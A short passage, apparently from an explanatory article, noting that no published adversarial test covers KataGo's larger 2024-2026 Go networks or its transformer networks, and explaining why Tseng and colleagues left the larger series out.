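No published test appears to cover the networks of 2025 and 2026. KataGo released the first of a series of larger and stronger networks in May 2024, and its transformer networks followed in 2026. Loop positions were already part of KataGo's training by then, but the earlier results don't show how a new adversary would perform against these networks. Tseng and colleagues left out the larger series because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run it without further programming.
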